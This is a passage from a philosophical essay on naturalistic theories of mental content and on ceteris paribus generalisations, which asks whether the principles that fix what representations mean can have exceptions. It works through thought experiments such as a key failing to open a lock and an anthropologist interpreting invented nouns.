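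Unlike Neander, Shea doesn't require anything inside the frog to have malfunctioned when it makes an error, since the environment may have caused the error. A state also doesn't have to be caused by what it represents. If patches of light on the ground triggered the state, and prey usually landed on them a moment later, the state would still represent where the prey was. Shea accepts the corresponding result for the kimu, which is that they represent the direction that is free of snorf if they are as simple as the systems he discusses.

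Shea's theory covers internal maps as well as detectors. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain, each correlate with a place, and the pattern in which they activate one another corresponds to the distances between those places. Rats use this pattern to work out short routes, so the correspondence helps explain how they reach their goals. On Shea's theory, the relations between the cells therefore represent distances, even though no single cell correlates with a distance.

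The theory doesn't decide between "flying insect" and "flying nutritious object" as the content of D. Shea thinks this is acceptable because the frog's system is too simple to support the distinction. The theory leaves less undecided in more complex systems, because their parts have to work together. For example, a system in the prefrontal cortex that judges the colour of moving dots has one state for the colour and another for what will bring a reward. The first could represent either that most of the dots are red or that the display has more red in it overall, and the second could likewise concern either the number of dots or the amount of colour. Of the four combinations, Shea allows only the two in which the states match, because a mismatch would make the system's success hard to explain.

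Shea's principle assumes that one fact can explain another whether or not anyone is interested in the explanation. If explanation depends on our interests, so does content, as a content pragmatist would expect. Shea replies that every other science would then be in the same position. Other critics object that his requirements are too weak to separate systems that represent from those that don't. For example, a plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light meets his condition for robustness, although only minimally.

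### Role in reasoning

Peacocke takes his base facts from a thinker's reasoning. His determination principle requires a concept's truth function to make the inferences she accepts as basic truth-preserving. It selects a single function for conjunction only because she accepts three such inferences. If she accepted only the step from p and q to p C q, where C is her concept, the compound would have to be true when both parts are true. The other three lines of the truth table would be open, leaving 2³ = 8 of the sixteen truth functions. If she also accepts the step from p C q to p, the compound must be false whenever p is false, which leaves two functions, conjunction and the one that always has the same truth value as p. Accepting the step from p C q to q excludes the second.

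In some cases, the principle gives no answer. Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", whose rules allow people to infer "p tonk q" from p, and q from "p tonk q". If p is true and q is false, the first rule requires "p tonk q" to be true and the second requires it to be false. No truth function satisfies both rules, so "tonk" has no semantic value, even if somebody finds the inferences compelling. This result is welcome because the two rules together would allow anyone to infer any claim from any other.

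Outside logic, it is harder to show that a concept has only one possible semantic value. Ludwig finds it extremely implausible that only one assignment of semantic values could make a thinker's use of her concepts rational, and he thinks Peacocke gives no argument that only one would. Suppose she judges that an emerald in front of her is green. Her judgement is just as true if her concept stands for gruen, since everything that anyone observes is gruen if and only if it is green. Something in her reasoning about unobserved things would have to determine which of the two her concept stands for. Ludwig also suspects that the account of conjunction is circular. To find an inference compelling because of its form, a thinker seems to have to recognise that it joins two contents with a connective, and she needs concepts to do that.

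The frog doesn't reason from D in this way, so Peacocke's principle assigns nothing to D. One could count what triggers D and what D makes the frog do as part of D's role. Peacocke does something similar for the concept of red, whose possession condition mentions the circumstances in which a thinker is disposed to judge that something is red. But doing this for D would bring back the base facts of the causal and functional theories, along with the question of whether D stands for flies or small dark things.

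Holism, the view that a concept's identity depends on all its connections with other concepts, also threatens theories of this kind. Suppose a biologist learns that an animal is a whale and infers that it isn't a fish, while a child infers that it is. If every inference counts, they have different concepts of a whale and can't really disagree about whether whales are fish. Peacocke limits the problem by counting only inferences that are primitive in the way those for conjunction are. He then needs a principled distinction between inferences that give a concept its identity and those that merely express beliefs, and W. V. Quine doubted that there is one. Timothy Williamson has argued that an expert may reject almost any supposedly basic inference for theoretical reasons and still understand the words.

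The threat is smaller for correctness conditions than for concepts. Two different roles can determine the same semantic value, so the biologist and the child may both be thinking about whales. But the principle must then allow for some mistakes, because if it had to make all of the child's inferences valid, including the one from "it's a whale" to "it's a fish", her concept could not be true of whales.

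### The best interpretation

Interpretationists accept that all of a thinker's beliefs matter to what each one means, and assign her beliefs the contents that fit best overall. The child's belief that whales are fish then carries little weight against her many true beliefs about whales. For Davidson, the base facts are which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances, and the principle is charity, which favours interpretations that make her largely rational and right. Davidson's theory gives the frog's D no content, because he thought only creatures with language have thoughts.

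Charity leaves much undetermined even for speakers. Suppose, to adapt an example of Davidson's, that everything has exactly one shadow. We can interpret "Rex" as standing for Rex's shadow and "is brown" as applying to the shadows of brown things. "Rex is brown" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as on the usual interpretation. Since we can do this for all names and predicates at once, we cannot tell from the sentences a speaker holds true whether she is talking about dogs or their shadows. Davidson accepted this and compared the two interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature.

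David Lewis wanted fewer ties between interpretations, so he added a preference for natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Being brown is more natural than being the shadow of something brown, and green is more natural than gruen. The best interpretation has to do well on both fit and naturalness, but these can conflict. People once called whales "fish". Interpreting their word as applying to whales would make more of their statements true, but excluding whales would give it a more natural meaning. Until someone specifies how to weigh fit against naturalness, we can't tell whether those speakers were mistaken about whales or meant something different by "fish".

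Robert Williams offers a more elaborate version in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He thinks perceptions and intentions get their contents from functions, as on teleological theories. On his view, beliefs and desires then have the contents that make the thinker most reasonable, given her experiences and her dispositions to act. Language gets its content from thought. Being reasonable requires having good reasons for one's beliefs as well as being consistent. For example, a woman's actions would make just as much sense if she believed the world ended ten miles beyond anywhere she will ever go. But she would have no good reason to believe this, so an interpretation that attributes this belief to her is worse than an ordinary one.

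This approach can also explain why Peacocke's rule for conjunction works. If it is reasonable to treat the three inferences as basic only when they preserve truth, then the thinker is most reasonable on the interpretation where her concept stands for conjunction. The rule then follows from a principle that also applies to other concepts, including those whose basic inferences are reasonable but not infallible. However, the principle uses the notion of reasonableness, which a naturalist would still have to explain. And since Williams relies on functions for perception, the dispute between Millikan and Neander about D also arises for his theory.

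### How much each theory covers

None of these principles alone covers every representation. Causal theorists usually offer only sufficient conditions for meaning, because nobody can causally interact with the addition function or with negation. They might account for a symbol for unicorns by appealing to a law that unicorns would cause it if they existed. But laws relate properties rather than individuals, so this doesn't help with Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once wrongly believed in. Angela Mendelovici adds that some representations may be wrong every time. If people represent objects as intrinsically heavy, and nothing is, then nothing with that property has ever caused the representation.

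The functional theories have limits of a different kind. Neander's account covers sensory and perceptual representations, and Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, describes its scope as low-level, non-conceptual cognition. Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. Papineau tries to extend functions to beliefs by starting with desires. A desire's content is the effect it has the function of producing, and a belief's content is the condition under which acting on it will satisfy the desire. On this account, if a man goes to the fridge because he wants food, he believes there is food in the fridge. But he also needs beliefs about where the fridge is, and even if all his beliefs are true, he may fail to get food for reasons he has never thought about. It is also hard to say what function a desire for sunny weather could have, since wanting it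 does nothing to bring it about.

*The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, by Papic, is the most systematic recent attack on whether these theories assign each representation a single content. Papic uses Kripke's sceptical challenge to test causal theories of reference, teleological theories, and theories that derive content from conscious experience. She concludes that none of them identifies what gives representations their contents, and that indeterminacy tends to return after each refinement. She doesn't devote a chapter to conceptual roles or to interpretation, so her results don't settle whether a theory like Williams's succeeds.

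Papic finds the failure perplexing because in practice nobody doubts that our words and thoughts have determinate meanings. That is a good reason to reject a theory on which "plus" might mean quus, but a much weaker reason to reject one that can't determine whether a frog represents "flying insect" or "flying nutritious object". We aren't nearly as confident about what frogs represent. A theory's failure to select one content is also different from a disagreement between theories. Millikan's and Neander's principles give D different contents, but each is meant to give it only one, so their disagreement doesn't show that D's content is indeterminate.

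So far, principles that cover more kinds of representation have tended not to give each representation a single content. Neander's principle gives D one content but applies only to perception, while Davidson's applies to every word in a speaker's language but can't settle whether a word refers to Rex or to his shadow. Lewis and Williams try to keep the wide coverage and still get a single content by adding naturalness or reasonableness to the principle. How far they succeed depends on how precisely they can say what naturalness or reasonableness requires.

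## Generalisations with exceptions and how they avoid being empty

When someone turns the right key in a lock, the lock opens. We rely on this generalisation even though most of us have occasionally turned the right key without the door opening. Philosophers of science call such a generalisation non-strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), it can fail even when everything it explicitly requires is in place. We need to know what a non-strict generalisation commits us to before we can ask whether the rule that fixes content may have exceptions, since a generalisation that allows any exception whatsoever commits us to nothing.

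Suppose a woman turns the key in her front door 100 times over a winter, and the lock opens 97 times. It fails once because it has frozen, once because a metal splinter has jammed its pins, and once because the door has sagged and is pressing on the bolt.

### Davidson's two kinds of rough generalisation

Davidson (1970), in *Mental Events*, sorts rough generalisations by how we could improve them. We can sharpen a homonomic generalisation by adding conditions in the vocabulary it already uses. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to its rise in temperature, but not if someone hammers on its ends. A physicist can deal with this exception in the vocabulary of physics, by adding that no outside force acts on the bar. A heteronomic generalisation also gives us reason to think that a precise law is at work, but we can state that law only in a different vocabulary. The generalisation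 about the key is probably heteronomic. We can add exceptions for ice and splinters, but an exact law would describe forces between pieces of metal and wouldn't mention keys or doors.

Davidson thinks that generalisations linking mental and physical events are heteronomic. Suppose we try to say in purely behavioural terms what it is for a man to believe there is life on Mars. We might start with his saying "Yes" when asked whether there is. But this shows his belief only if he understands English, notices the question and means to answer it, which are all mental conditions. Davidson expects that however many such conditions we added, we would always need another.

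He regards such failures only as hints. His main argument is that different constraints govern mental and physical concepts. We can't measure length unless "longer than" is transitive, so that if a is longer than b and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c. Similarly, he argues, we can't attribute beliefs and desires to a person unless they make that person largely consistent and rational. We must therefore be ready to revise our account of one belief as we learn about the others. A strict law connecting the belief with a physical state would rule out such revision, because the physical state would settle what the person believed whatever else we found out.

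Davidson doesn't claim to have proved his conclusion. He allows that a generalisation linking the mental and the physical might happen to be true without exception, but he thinks we would have no reason to believe it was more than roughly true. He also accepts that the mental may supervene on the physical, but denies that this guarantees strict laws.

Heteronomic generalisations are still useful. The woman can say that turning the key opened the lock this morning, and expect it to do so tomorrow, without knowing the exact law. Jerry Fodor accepted that psychological generalisations have exceptions but insisted they are neither false nor uninformative. To defend this, he had to explain what they mean.

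### Hedged, statistical and approximate generalisations

According to Davidson, people assume their rough generalisations are only roughly true, state them as probabilities, or protect them with escape clauses. The evidence that counts against a generalisation is different in each case.

Suppose the lock's manufacturer states that a quarter turn of the key draws the bolt back 20 millimetres. If measurements give between 19.8 and 20.1 millimetres, the statement is inexact on almost every turn, but we wouldn't call those turns exceptions. As an approximate generalisation, it fails only if the error is too large for its purpose, for example if the bolt moves 15 millimetres and stays caught in the frame. Earman and Roberts treat Boyle's law in this way in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (1999). The law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, is false because it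 ignores the volume of the gas's molecules, but for some gases and conditions it is accurate enough for most uses. They think adding "other things being equal" to the law gains nothing.

The claim that the lock opens on 97 per cent of turns is statistical. No single failure refutes it, and the causes of the failures don't matter, but if the lock opened on only 80 of the next 100 turns, we would have strong evidence against it. A statistical generalisation can even be strict. *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties* (Rupert 2008) points out that a probabilistic law of fundamental physics counts as strict if the probability never varies. The generalisation about the lock isn't strict in this sense, because the 97 per cent varies with the weather and the hinges.

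The claim that turning a key opens its lock, other things being equal, allows for exceptions. Even a hundred failures in a hard frost would not refute it, but one failure would count against it if the lock was in perfect order and nothing was interfering with it.

### False or empty

Hedged generalisations face a dilemma that Earman and Roberts take from Marc Lange. Suppose someone turns a key 100 times and the lock opens 97 times. Without a hedge, the claim that the lock opens when she turns the key is false, because it stayed shut 3 times. With a hedge, the claim may mean only that the lock opens when she turns the key unless something prevents it from opening, which would be true even of a key that never worked. We could equally say that the lock stays shut when she turns the key unless something prevents it from staying shut. That is compatible with the same 97 successes and 3 failures,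 so we learn nothing about the key from either sentence.

Some generalisations can be made exact by listing their exceptions. Earman and Roberts call a hedge lazy if the speaker could replace it with an explicit condition, as a physicist could in the case of the metal bar. But for many generalisations nobody knows how to complete the list. Rupert's *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (2007) considers the claim that a person will attempt whatever she believes is the most efficient way to get what she wants. She may not attempt it if, for example, she hates the consequences, thinks she can't do it, gets distracted or has a brain haemorrhage.

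The wording of the hedge can also mislead. In the claim that, other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely, the hedge means that we are comparing cases that are otherwise alike. But if the lock is frozen both before and after the woman turns the key, it stays shut even though other things are equal. In her claim, the hedge means that disturbing factors are absent. We then have to explain what counts as a disturbing factor without defining it as whatever keeps the lock shut.

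### Fodor's completing conditions

Fodor's (1991) solution is that the missing conditions exist even if the speaker can't state them in her own vocabulary. There are many physically different ways of turning a key, which vary in the force of the hand, the temperature of the metal and so on, and Fodor calls these the realisers of turning the key. A completer for a realiser is a further condition that guarantees the result together with the realiser, although neither would guarantee it alone. For example, if the woman turns a cold key with moderate force, a completer might be that the pins can move freely and nothing is pressing on the bolt.

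On the simplest version, a hedged generalisation is true if every realiser has a completer. The failure in the frost is then harmless, because turning the key in the same way would have opened the lock if there had been no ice in it. Fischer explains in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Psychological Ceteris Paribus Laws* that Stephen Schiffer tried out a definition of this kind to argue against hedged laws in psychology. Schiffer objected that some realisers of a psychological state probably have no completer. There may be ways for a brain to realise a desire that no further condition would turn into action. Similarly, if the key is so corroded that it snaps at any resistance, turning it will not open the lock under any conditions.

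Fodor accepted the objection and weakened his requirement. A realiser with no completer for the generalisation now needs only to have completers for many other laws about the same state. Peter Mott replied that this would make "other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt" true. Perhaps no realiser of thirst has a completer for eating salt, but each presumably has completers for many genuine laws about thirst. Arnold Silverberg proposed adding that sufficiently many realisers must have completers for the generalisation itself. Earman and Roberts think this handles Mott's example, but they share Silverberg's own worry that "sufficiently many" is as vague as "other things being equal", which it is supposed to explain.

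James Woodward raised a problem that Silverberg's addition doesn't solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument that Fodor's account implies that all charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared, other things being equal, for any value of n, because some surrounding conditions would give a charged particle that acceleration. The same problem arises with the lock. Turning the key would boil the kettle if someone had wired the kettle's switch to the lock. Neither the wiring nor turning the key would boil the kettle alone, so the wiring is a completer. Almost every way of turning the key has a completer of this kind. Fodor's condition therefore implies that turning the key boils the kettle, other things being equal, even in a house where nobody has connected them.

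### Independent explanations of the exceptions

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) look at the exceptions that actually occur. They compare a hedge to a cheque, with which the speaker promises that something other than the generalisation will explain each failure. They don't attempt to give full truth conditions. They propose that "Fs are G, other things being equal" is true and not empty if it meets three conditions:

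1. F and G are the kinds of property that can figure in laws.
2. Whenever something is F but not G, some independent factor explains why. To be independent, the factor must also explain something else, which neither follows logically from the failure nor depends causally on it.
3. In at least one actual case, either the generalisation helps explain why something is G, or an independent factor explains why it isn't.

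The woman's claim passes this test. The ice that kept the lock shut also explains why the padlock on her shed wouldn't open that morning. The splinter also explains a grating noise, and the sagging hinges explain a scrape on the floor. If the only explanation for the lock staying shut had been a mysterious force that affected nothing else, she would not have kept her promise.

Earman and Roberts object that absurd generalisations also pass. Their example is that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its thermal properties. The same goes for other spheres that don't conduct. The claim about the kettle passes too. Whenever the woman turns her key and the kettle stays cold, it stays cold because nobody has switched it on, which also explains why its light is off.

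These examples pass because Pietroski and Rey require an explanation of every failure but don't require F to have anything to do with G. The natural remedy is to add that F must be relevant to G. But Earman and Roberts suspect that we understand this kind of relevance through our idea of a law, in which case the definition would be circular.

Gerhard Schurz argues that the test also presupposes determinism. Suppose the woman replaces her lock with an electronic one, in which a truly random event blocks the signal 3 times in 100. Nothing explains why the lock stays shut on those occasions and not on others, so her claim fails the test. But a good explanation of how the lock works might include this randomness.

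### The conditions under which a mechanism works

Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, makes the connection between F and G part of what a hedged generalisation means. He observes that people who make such claims usually have a particular causal mechanism in mind, which he calls the target mechanism, even if they don't know how it works. On his account, "Fs are G, other things being equal" means that when conditions O hold, being F brings about being G through the target mechanism. O is the smallest set of conditions that guarantees that whatever the mechanism needs is present, nothing interferes with it, and nothing undoes its effect.

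In an ordinary lock, the key lifts a row of pins to the right height so that a cylinder can turn and draw back the bolt. O includes the conditions that the pins can move and that nothing is holding the bolt in place. None of the three failures met all these conditions, so they are not counterexamples. If the woman has never seen the inside of a lock, she can't list the conditions, but they are still part of what she claims. Strevens calls this part of the content opaque.

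Strevens defends opacity with an imaginary case. Biologists who believe that ravens are black find a population of grey ravens and abandon their belief. Decades later they learn that a pollutant had blocked the development of the birds' plumage. He thinks they would conclude that the grey ravens had never been relevant, because the claim had always been about ravens' natural colouring mechanism. The claim could still have been false, for example if that mechanism had made ravens grey and the black ones had been ill. Similarly, the woman's claim that turning the key to the left opens the lock is false, however she hedges it, if a lock in perfect order responds by pushing the bolt further into the frame.

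This also deals with the kettle example. If a hedged claim required only that some possible mechanism connect F with G, a contraption of wires would make it true. Strevens rejects that reading because it would make such claims almost trivially true. On his account, the speaker must have picked out an actual mechanism. If there is none, he regards the claim as defective rather than false, as with the claim that "hysteria", a Victorian diagnosis, causes insomnia.

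Strevens uses an example from astronomy to explain how someone can pick out a mechanism she doesn't understand. Henrietta Leavitt found that among certain variable stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud, the brighter ones had longer cycles. She didn't know why they varied, but her hypothesis was about whatever made those stars vary. She can pick out a mechanism this way only if most of the stars in her sample share one and there is a fact about which other stars share it. Strevens proposes that two stars share a mechanism if the same causal explanation applies to both, ignoring details that make no difference to the explanation. So he needs an account of explanation on which scientists don't decide case by case what is relevant.

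Some samples contain more than one mechanism. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes both raise blood sugar, but in type 1 the body can't produce insulin, while in type 2 its cells don't respond properly to it. Researchers who didn't know this might have claimed that diabetes raises blood sugar, other things being equal. Strevens suggests several ways to interpret "other things being equal" here, one of which is that the conditions for both mechanisms must hold. He doesn't choose between them, because he thinks the claim could have guided research even if its content was partly indeterminate.

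It can also be unclear whether something is an interference or part of the mechanism. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation brought lower unemployment. Strevens thinks this was false even as a hedged claim. There is a mechanism that works this way provided people's expectations about inflation stay constant, but the economists were talking about the mechanisms actually driving post-war economies, in which expectations could easily change. Similarly, suppose the cylinder of the woman's lock is so worn that it sticks 3 times in 100. Her claim may be true if she is talking about the lock as its maker designed it, because the wear is then an interference, but it is false if she is talking about the lock as it is now. Her intentions may not be precise enough to settle which she means.

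On this account, the number of failures doesn't affect whether a hedged claim is true. The claim about the key would be just as true if frost had kept the lock shut 97 times out of 100. Strevens gives the example that sperm fertilise eggs, although very few do. Schurz, by contrast, argues that when biologists say what organisms normally do, they imply that organisms do it in most cases. He argues that evolved systems have to stay in their normal states most of the time, or they would not have survived. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers have challenged this inference.

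### Whether to look for truth conditions at all

Schiffer doubts that hedged sentences in psychology have truth conditions. His example is the claim that, other things being equal, a person who wants something will take steps to get it. Many physical conditions could stop her, and psychologists probably couldn't describe most of them in psychological terms. So the hedge can't stand for a list of psychological exceptions, and Schiffer doesn't think it stands for anything else definite.

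Earman and Roberts argue that we shouldn't look for truth conditions. They first construct the best definition they can. A hedged generalisation is true for a given science if:

1. Scientists can't systematically produce violations of it using that science's techniques.
2. Under some conditions, it is at least approximately true.
3. Those conditions hold in most of the cases to which scientists intend to apply it.

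The second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of a closed system never decreases, meets this definition. Tiny violations are visible under a microscope, but nobody has used them to build a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can say precisely what "most cases" means because they can explain the law in terms of the statistics of molecules, yet they don't hedge the law. Psychologists and economists do hedge their generalisations, but can't define "most cases" precisely. Earman and Roberts conclude that scientists hedge when they have a vague but useful generalisation and hope to find a similar but better one. In their view, this takes more research, which a philosopher's analysis of the hedge can't replace.

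They don't think this makes psychology or economics less scientific, since many results in these fields are definite statistical claims. For example, a study of farming societies between 1948 and 1970 related cultivators' political activity to their economic relations with non-cultivators, controlling for factors such as how close progressive urban parties were. Such a result can help explain events without being a law. The woman could report that the lock opened on 97 of 100 turns last winter, but she couldn't infer from this whether to expect trouble after she had repaired the door and the frost had ended.

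The argument assumes that a hedge gets its content from a list of conditions or from a precise meaning of "most cases". In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, Lange holds that the members of a science can instead share an understanding of a hedge without being able to spell it out. He gives the example that only aristocrats were commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or had committed fraud, or had shown special gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that". Earman and Roberts reply that the scientists might also change what they count as an interference whenever the data are inconvenient, without noticing that they are doing so. Astrologers similarly defend the claim that time of birth determines character by saying that only a trained astrologer knows when it applies.

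On Strevens's account, investigators can't change the content of a hedge in this way, because that content depends on the mechanism. This answers the doubt about truth conditions for claims that have a target mechanism, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can test them. The biologists rejected a true claim about ravens for decades because they didn't know about the pollutant. The woman's claim is easier to test, since a locksmith can take her lock apart. If he finds ice or a splinter, her claim may still be true, but if he finds the lock in perfect order, he has evidence against it. He can check this without assuming that turning the key opens the lock, whereas the astrologer has no comparable way to check whether something interfered with the influence of the stars.

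## Whether the rule that fixes content may itself have exceptions

Suppose a language has 100 nouns, and an anthropologist proposes a determination principle for them: a noun stands for the species or substance that speakers most often apply it to. She checks the results against everything else she knows about the speakers, and the principle gives the right content for 97 of the nouns. One of the other three is "velk". Over a year, speakers applied it to six stones that were pyrite, or fool's gold, and four that were gold, so her principle implies that "velk" stands for pyrite. But speakers withdrew the word whenever a goldsmith tested a stone and found pyrite, and they would pay as much for velk as their neighbours pay for gold. She concludes that "velk" stands for gold.

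Two different things in this story might count as exceptions. Speakers misapplied "velk" six times, and these were misrepresentations because the word stood for gold the whole time. The principle also failed, because "velk" met its condition for standing for pyrite but stood for gold. Either can happen without the other. If speakers had applied "velk" to six gold stones and four pyrite ones, they would have made four mistakes, but the principle would have correctly implied that the word stood for gold. Speakers applied "brin", another of the three problem words, 50 times, always to something edible and 30 times to barley. The word stands for food, so they made no mistakes, but her principle wrongly implies that it stands for barley.

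Every determination theory has to allow for speakers' mistakes. Whether it may also allow exceptions for words like "velk" and "brin" depends on what gives those words their contents.

### What could fix the other three

The anthropologist might be able to add a further rule that if speakers regularly withdraw a word after a test, the word stands for whatever passes the test. Her principle would then cover 98 nouns. If she found similar clauses for the other two, she would have a strict principle, and her original one would have been a first approximation to it. But each clause has to apply to more than the word that prompted it. If she just adds that "brin" stands for food, she has added a dictionary entry, and Field's objection to lists applies to it.

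Perhaps nothing fixes the content of the last problem word, "oss". Speakers applied it seven times to one species of beetle and three times to another that looks the same. Nobody has ever told the two apart or had any reason to. The principle implies that "oss" stands for the first species and that speakers made three mistakes. It seems more plausible that no fact settles whether the word stands for the first species or for both. This is still an exception to the principle, which gives a definite content to a word that has none. But the anthropologist could cover it with another general rule, for example that a word's content is indeterminate between two candidates if nothing speakers do depends on the difference. A theory can therefore explain why some contents are indeterminate.

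Finally, it might be a basic fact that "velk" stands for gold. Anyone who holds this needs a reason not to say the same about the other 97 nouns, whose contents the principle was supposed to explain. Horwich's argument about causes also applies, since what speakers mean by "velk" affects what they pay for it. And if nothing in the base facts makes the word stand for gold, it is hard to see why speakers in an exactly similar community couldn't mean pyrite by it. Supervenience would then fail. A defender could preserve supervenience by replying that the base facts as a whole guarantee the content, but would have to accept that nothing explains why they do.

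### Loose rules and strict supervenience

If content supervenes on base facts without exception, it may seem that a rule taking base facts to contents can't have exceptions either. But suppose a neighbouring people have the word "tarn", which they also applied to six pyrite stones and four gold ones. They want stones that give off sparks when struck, which pyrite does and gold doesn't, and they withdraw the word from any stone that fails to spark. "Tarn" stands for pyrite, as the anthropologist's principle predicts. We can then argue as follows:

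1. The principle uses only part of the base, namely how often speakers apply a word to each kind of thing.
2. "Velk" and "tarn" are alike in that part of the base but differ in another part, the tests that speakers respect.
3. Supervenience rules out a difference in content only between words that are alike in the whole base.

Therefore "velk" can be an exception to the principle even if content supervenes strictly on the whole base.

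This kind of exception would be impossible if the principle's condition specified every base fact. Two words that met the condition would be alike in all those facts, so a difference in their contents would violate supervenience. Anyone who accepts both supervenience and a non-strict principle therefore has to accept that the principle leaves out something relevant.

It doesn't follow that anyone could state a complete rule. Child thinks nobody can do so informatively in non-semantic terms. If he is right, we would still know that any community exactly like the speakers of "velk" in every base fact uses the word for gold. But no two actual communities are exactly alike, so we could never use this to work out what a new word stands for. For example, if speakers in a third community withdrew a word after half of the goldsmith's tests and ignored the rest, supervenience would guarantee that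 the base facts settled its content, but we couldn't work out what it was. It would also be hard to explain why tests matter to the content of "velk", because claiming that a fact makes a difference implies something about other cases in which it is present or absent.

Frequency of use would still partly explain the contents of the other 97 nouns, roughly as turning a key explains why a lock opens. The explanation requires that nothing like the goldsmith's test interferes and that we can recognise interference without already knowing what the words mean.

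### Shea's case for robust generalisations and for pluralism

Shea thinks that a naturalist can accept generalisations of this kind. On his view, a naturalistic account of content must be compatible with supervenience on the physical, but it needn't be a reduction. Many sciences deal in properties that nobody can reduce to basic physics. Shea counts these properties as natural because they supervene on the physical and have substantive explanatory connections with properties in other sciences. Such connections can be robust without being exceptionless. He is arguing by analogy and claims only that some kinds of content may be similar. The argument answers the objection that non-strict principles would be unscientific, but it doesn't provide an example of such a principle.

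In the same paper Shea defends pluralism, the view that different facts may determine content in different kinds of system. He points out that each of the main theories drew support from different research. Correlational theories drew on studies of neurons that fire when a horizontal line is in view. Theories based on structural correspondence drew on studies of how animals navigate, and teleological theories on studies of honeybee dances and the signals vervet monkeys give about predators. No theory covers all the cases. Shea thinks progress stalled after the 1980s because philosophers wanted one account of what may be several different things.

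Pluralism doesn't imply that any principle has exceptions. Suppose correlation determines the contents of detectors and structural correspondence determines the contents of maps. Both principles could hold without exception within their own domains. If someone applied the correlational principle to all representations, maps would look like exceptions, but only because she had applied it outside its domain.

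A pluralist needs a way to tell which principle applies to which system. Otherwise she could protect any principle by assigning each failure to a different kind of system. If she can sort systems by their internal organisation, without first deciding what they represent, then her principles and her sorting method together amount to one theory with several clauses, which would partly satisfy the wish for a single account. Shea doesn't offer such a method in this paper, but he does identify something the cases have in common. In each, content helps explain how a system performs a task, because it captures how the system's internal parts are connected with things outside it.

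He also proposes a way to find out about contents before anyone has a principle. If a successful explanation in psychology or neuroscience relies on certain contents, we can treat this as evidence, open to revision, that the system has them. In one of his examples, people choose rapidly between options that are rewarded only some of the time. Rival theories can predict the same choices but postulate different internal quantities on each trial, so researchers can look for brain activity that varies with those quantities. The results favour temporal-difference learning, a theory on which people keep revising their expectations of reward.

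We need evidence of this sort to recognise exceptions. The anthropologist could tell that "velk" was an exception because she had prices and withdrawals to compare with her principle. If she had used the principle to decide what every noun stood for, it would have been right about all 100, and the result would have been worthless.

### What a speaker would say, other things being equal

A principle is non-strict if most but not all things that meet its condition have the content it assigns. The condition may also contain a hedge, as in the principle that a speaker means addition by "+" just when, other things being equal, she would answer with the sum. It could be true without exception that anyone who meets this condition means addition, but it is hard to explain what it takes to meet it.

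Suppose a speaker regularly forgets to carry, so she answers 115 when asked for 68 + 57. If she means whatever function fits her answers, she means one whose value for those numbers is 115, and she has made no mistake. The hedge is supposed to exclude such answers. According to Papic, Kripke replies that however we spell out the hedge, we either get the wrong function or assume the right one. If we require that the speaker be well rested and have plenty of time, she may still forget to carry. If we require that she make no mistakes, we get addition only because we have counted 115 as a mistake, which presupposes that she means addition.

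Very large numbers cause a similar problem. Some would take longer than a lifetime to read out, so we would have to consider what the speaker would say if she had a longer life and a better memory. We have no idea what she would say unless we assume that she would go on adding.

Strevens's account of hedges doesn't solve this, even though it lets a hedge refer to conditions that nobody can list. On his account, the conditions are those in which a particular mechanism works without interference. Forgetting to carry might be interference with a mechanism for adding, or part of a mechanism for computing some other function. When a worn lock sticks, a locksmith can consult the maker's design to decide whether the wear is interference. But nobody designed the speaker's habits, and using what she means by "+" to decide would be circular.

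### Ideal conditions and misleading beliefs

In his 1989 survey Boghossian argued that this circularity affects every attempt to pick out a concept's content by what a thinker would apply it to in ideal conditions. Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, discusses the argument and Boghossian's example of Neil, who takes a currawong, an Australian bird, for a magpie. Neil may do this because he thinks that magpies look like that, or that they are the only birds in the area. He may even believe whatever the Pope says and think the Pope has called this bird a magpie. The argument runs:

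1. What a thinker comes to believe about something he sees depends on what else he believes.
2. Indefinitely many combinations of background beliefs could lead Neil to take another bird for a magpie.
3. Conditions in which he would apply his concept only to magpies must exclude all of these combinations.
4. To exclude them without mentioning content, we would have to say in non-semantic terms what it is for a state to be a belief with a certain content.

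Therefore we can specify ideal conditions only if we already have the theory of content that they were meant to provide.

Greenberg agrees that nobody could specify such conditions, but he doubts that the problem is circularity. Even a complete theory of content might not give us a finite way to exclude all the beliefs that could mislead Neil. He adds that Boghossian omitted the charge of circularity from a 1991 article and claimed instead that it is incredible that any situation described in non-semantic terms could guarantee the absence of all such beliefs. This is a better argument, but it doesn't show that a theory needs the guarantee.

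Suppose we require only that misleading beliefs be rare in ideal conditions, not that they never occur. In good light and at close range, Neil applies his concept to 97 magpies and 3 currawongs. The content "magpie" fits 97 of these applications, but "magpie or currawong" fits all 100. If ideal conditions guaranteed that no misleading beliefs occurred, Neil would never have applied the concept to a currawong, so nothing would have favoured the disjunctive content. Without that guarantee, we need a further principle to explain why "magpie" is the right content even though it fits less well. That principle might appeal to naturalness, as Lewis does, or to function, as Millikan does, but it would then do more than the ideal conditions to determine content.

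Appealing to a whole community doesn't help either. Boghossian observes that many mistakes have causes that affect everyone. If cows look like horses under certain conditions, the whole community may be disposed to call them horses.

Greenberg describes another problem that would arise even if nobody made mistakes. Suppose that, because of something in her childhood, the smell of cardamom makes a woman think of home as reliably as the smell of her own house does. She hasn't mistaken cardamom for her home, so there is no interference for ideal conditions to remove. Yet a theory that explains a thought's content by what reliably causes it still has to exclude cardamom. We would naturally say that the smell reminds her of home and that she isn't applying her concept of home to it. A reductive theory has to draw this distinction without mentioning her intentions.

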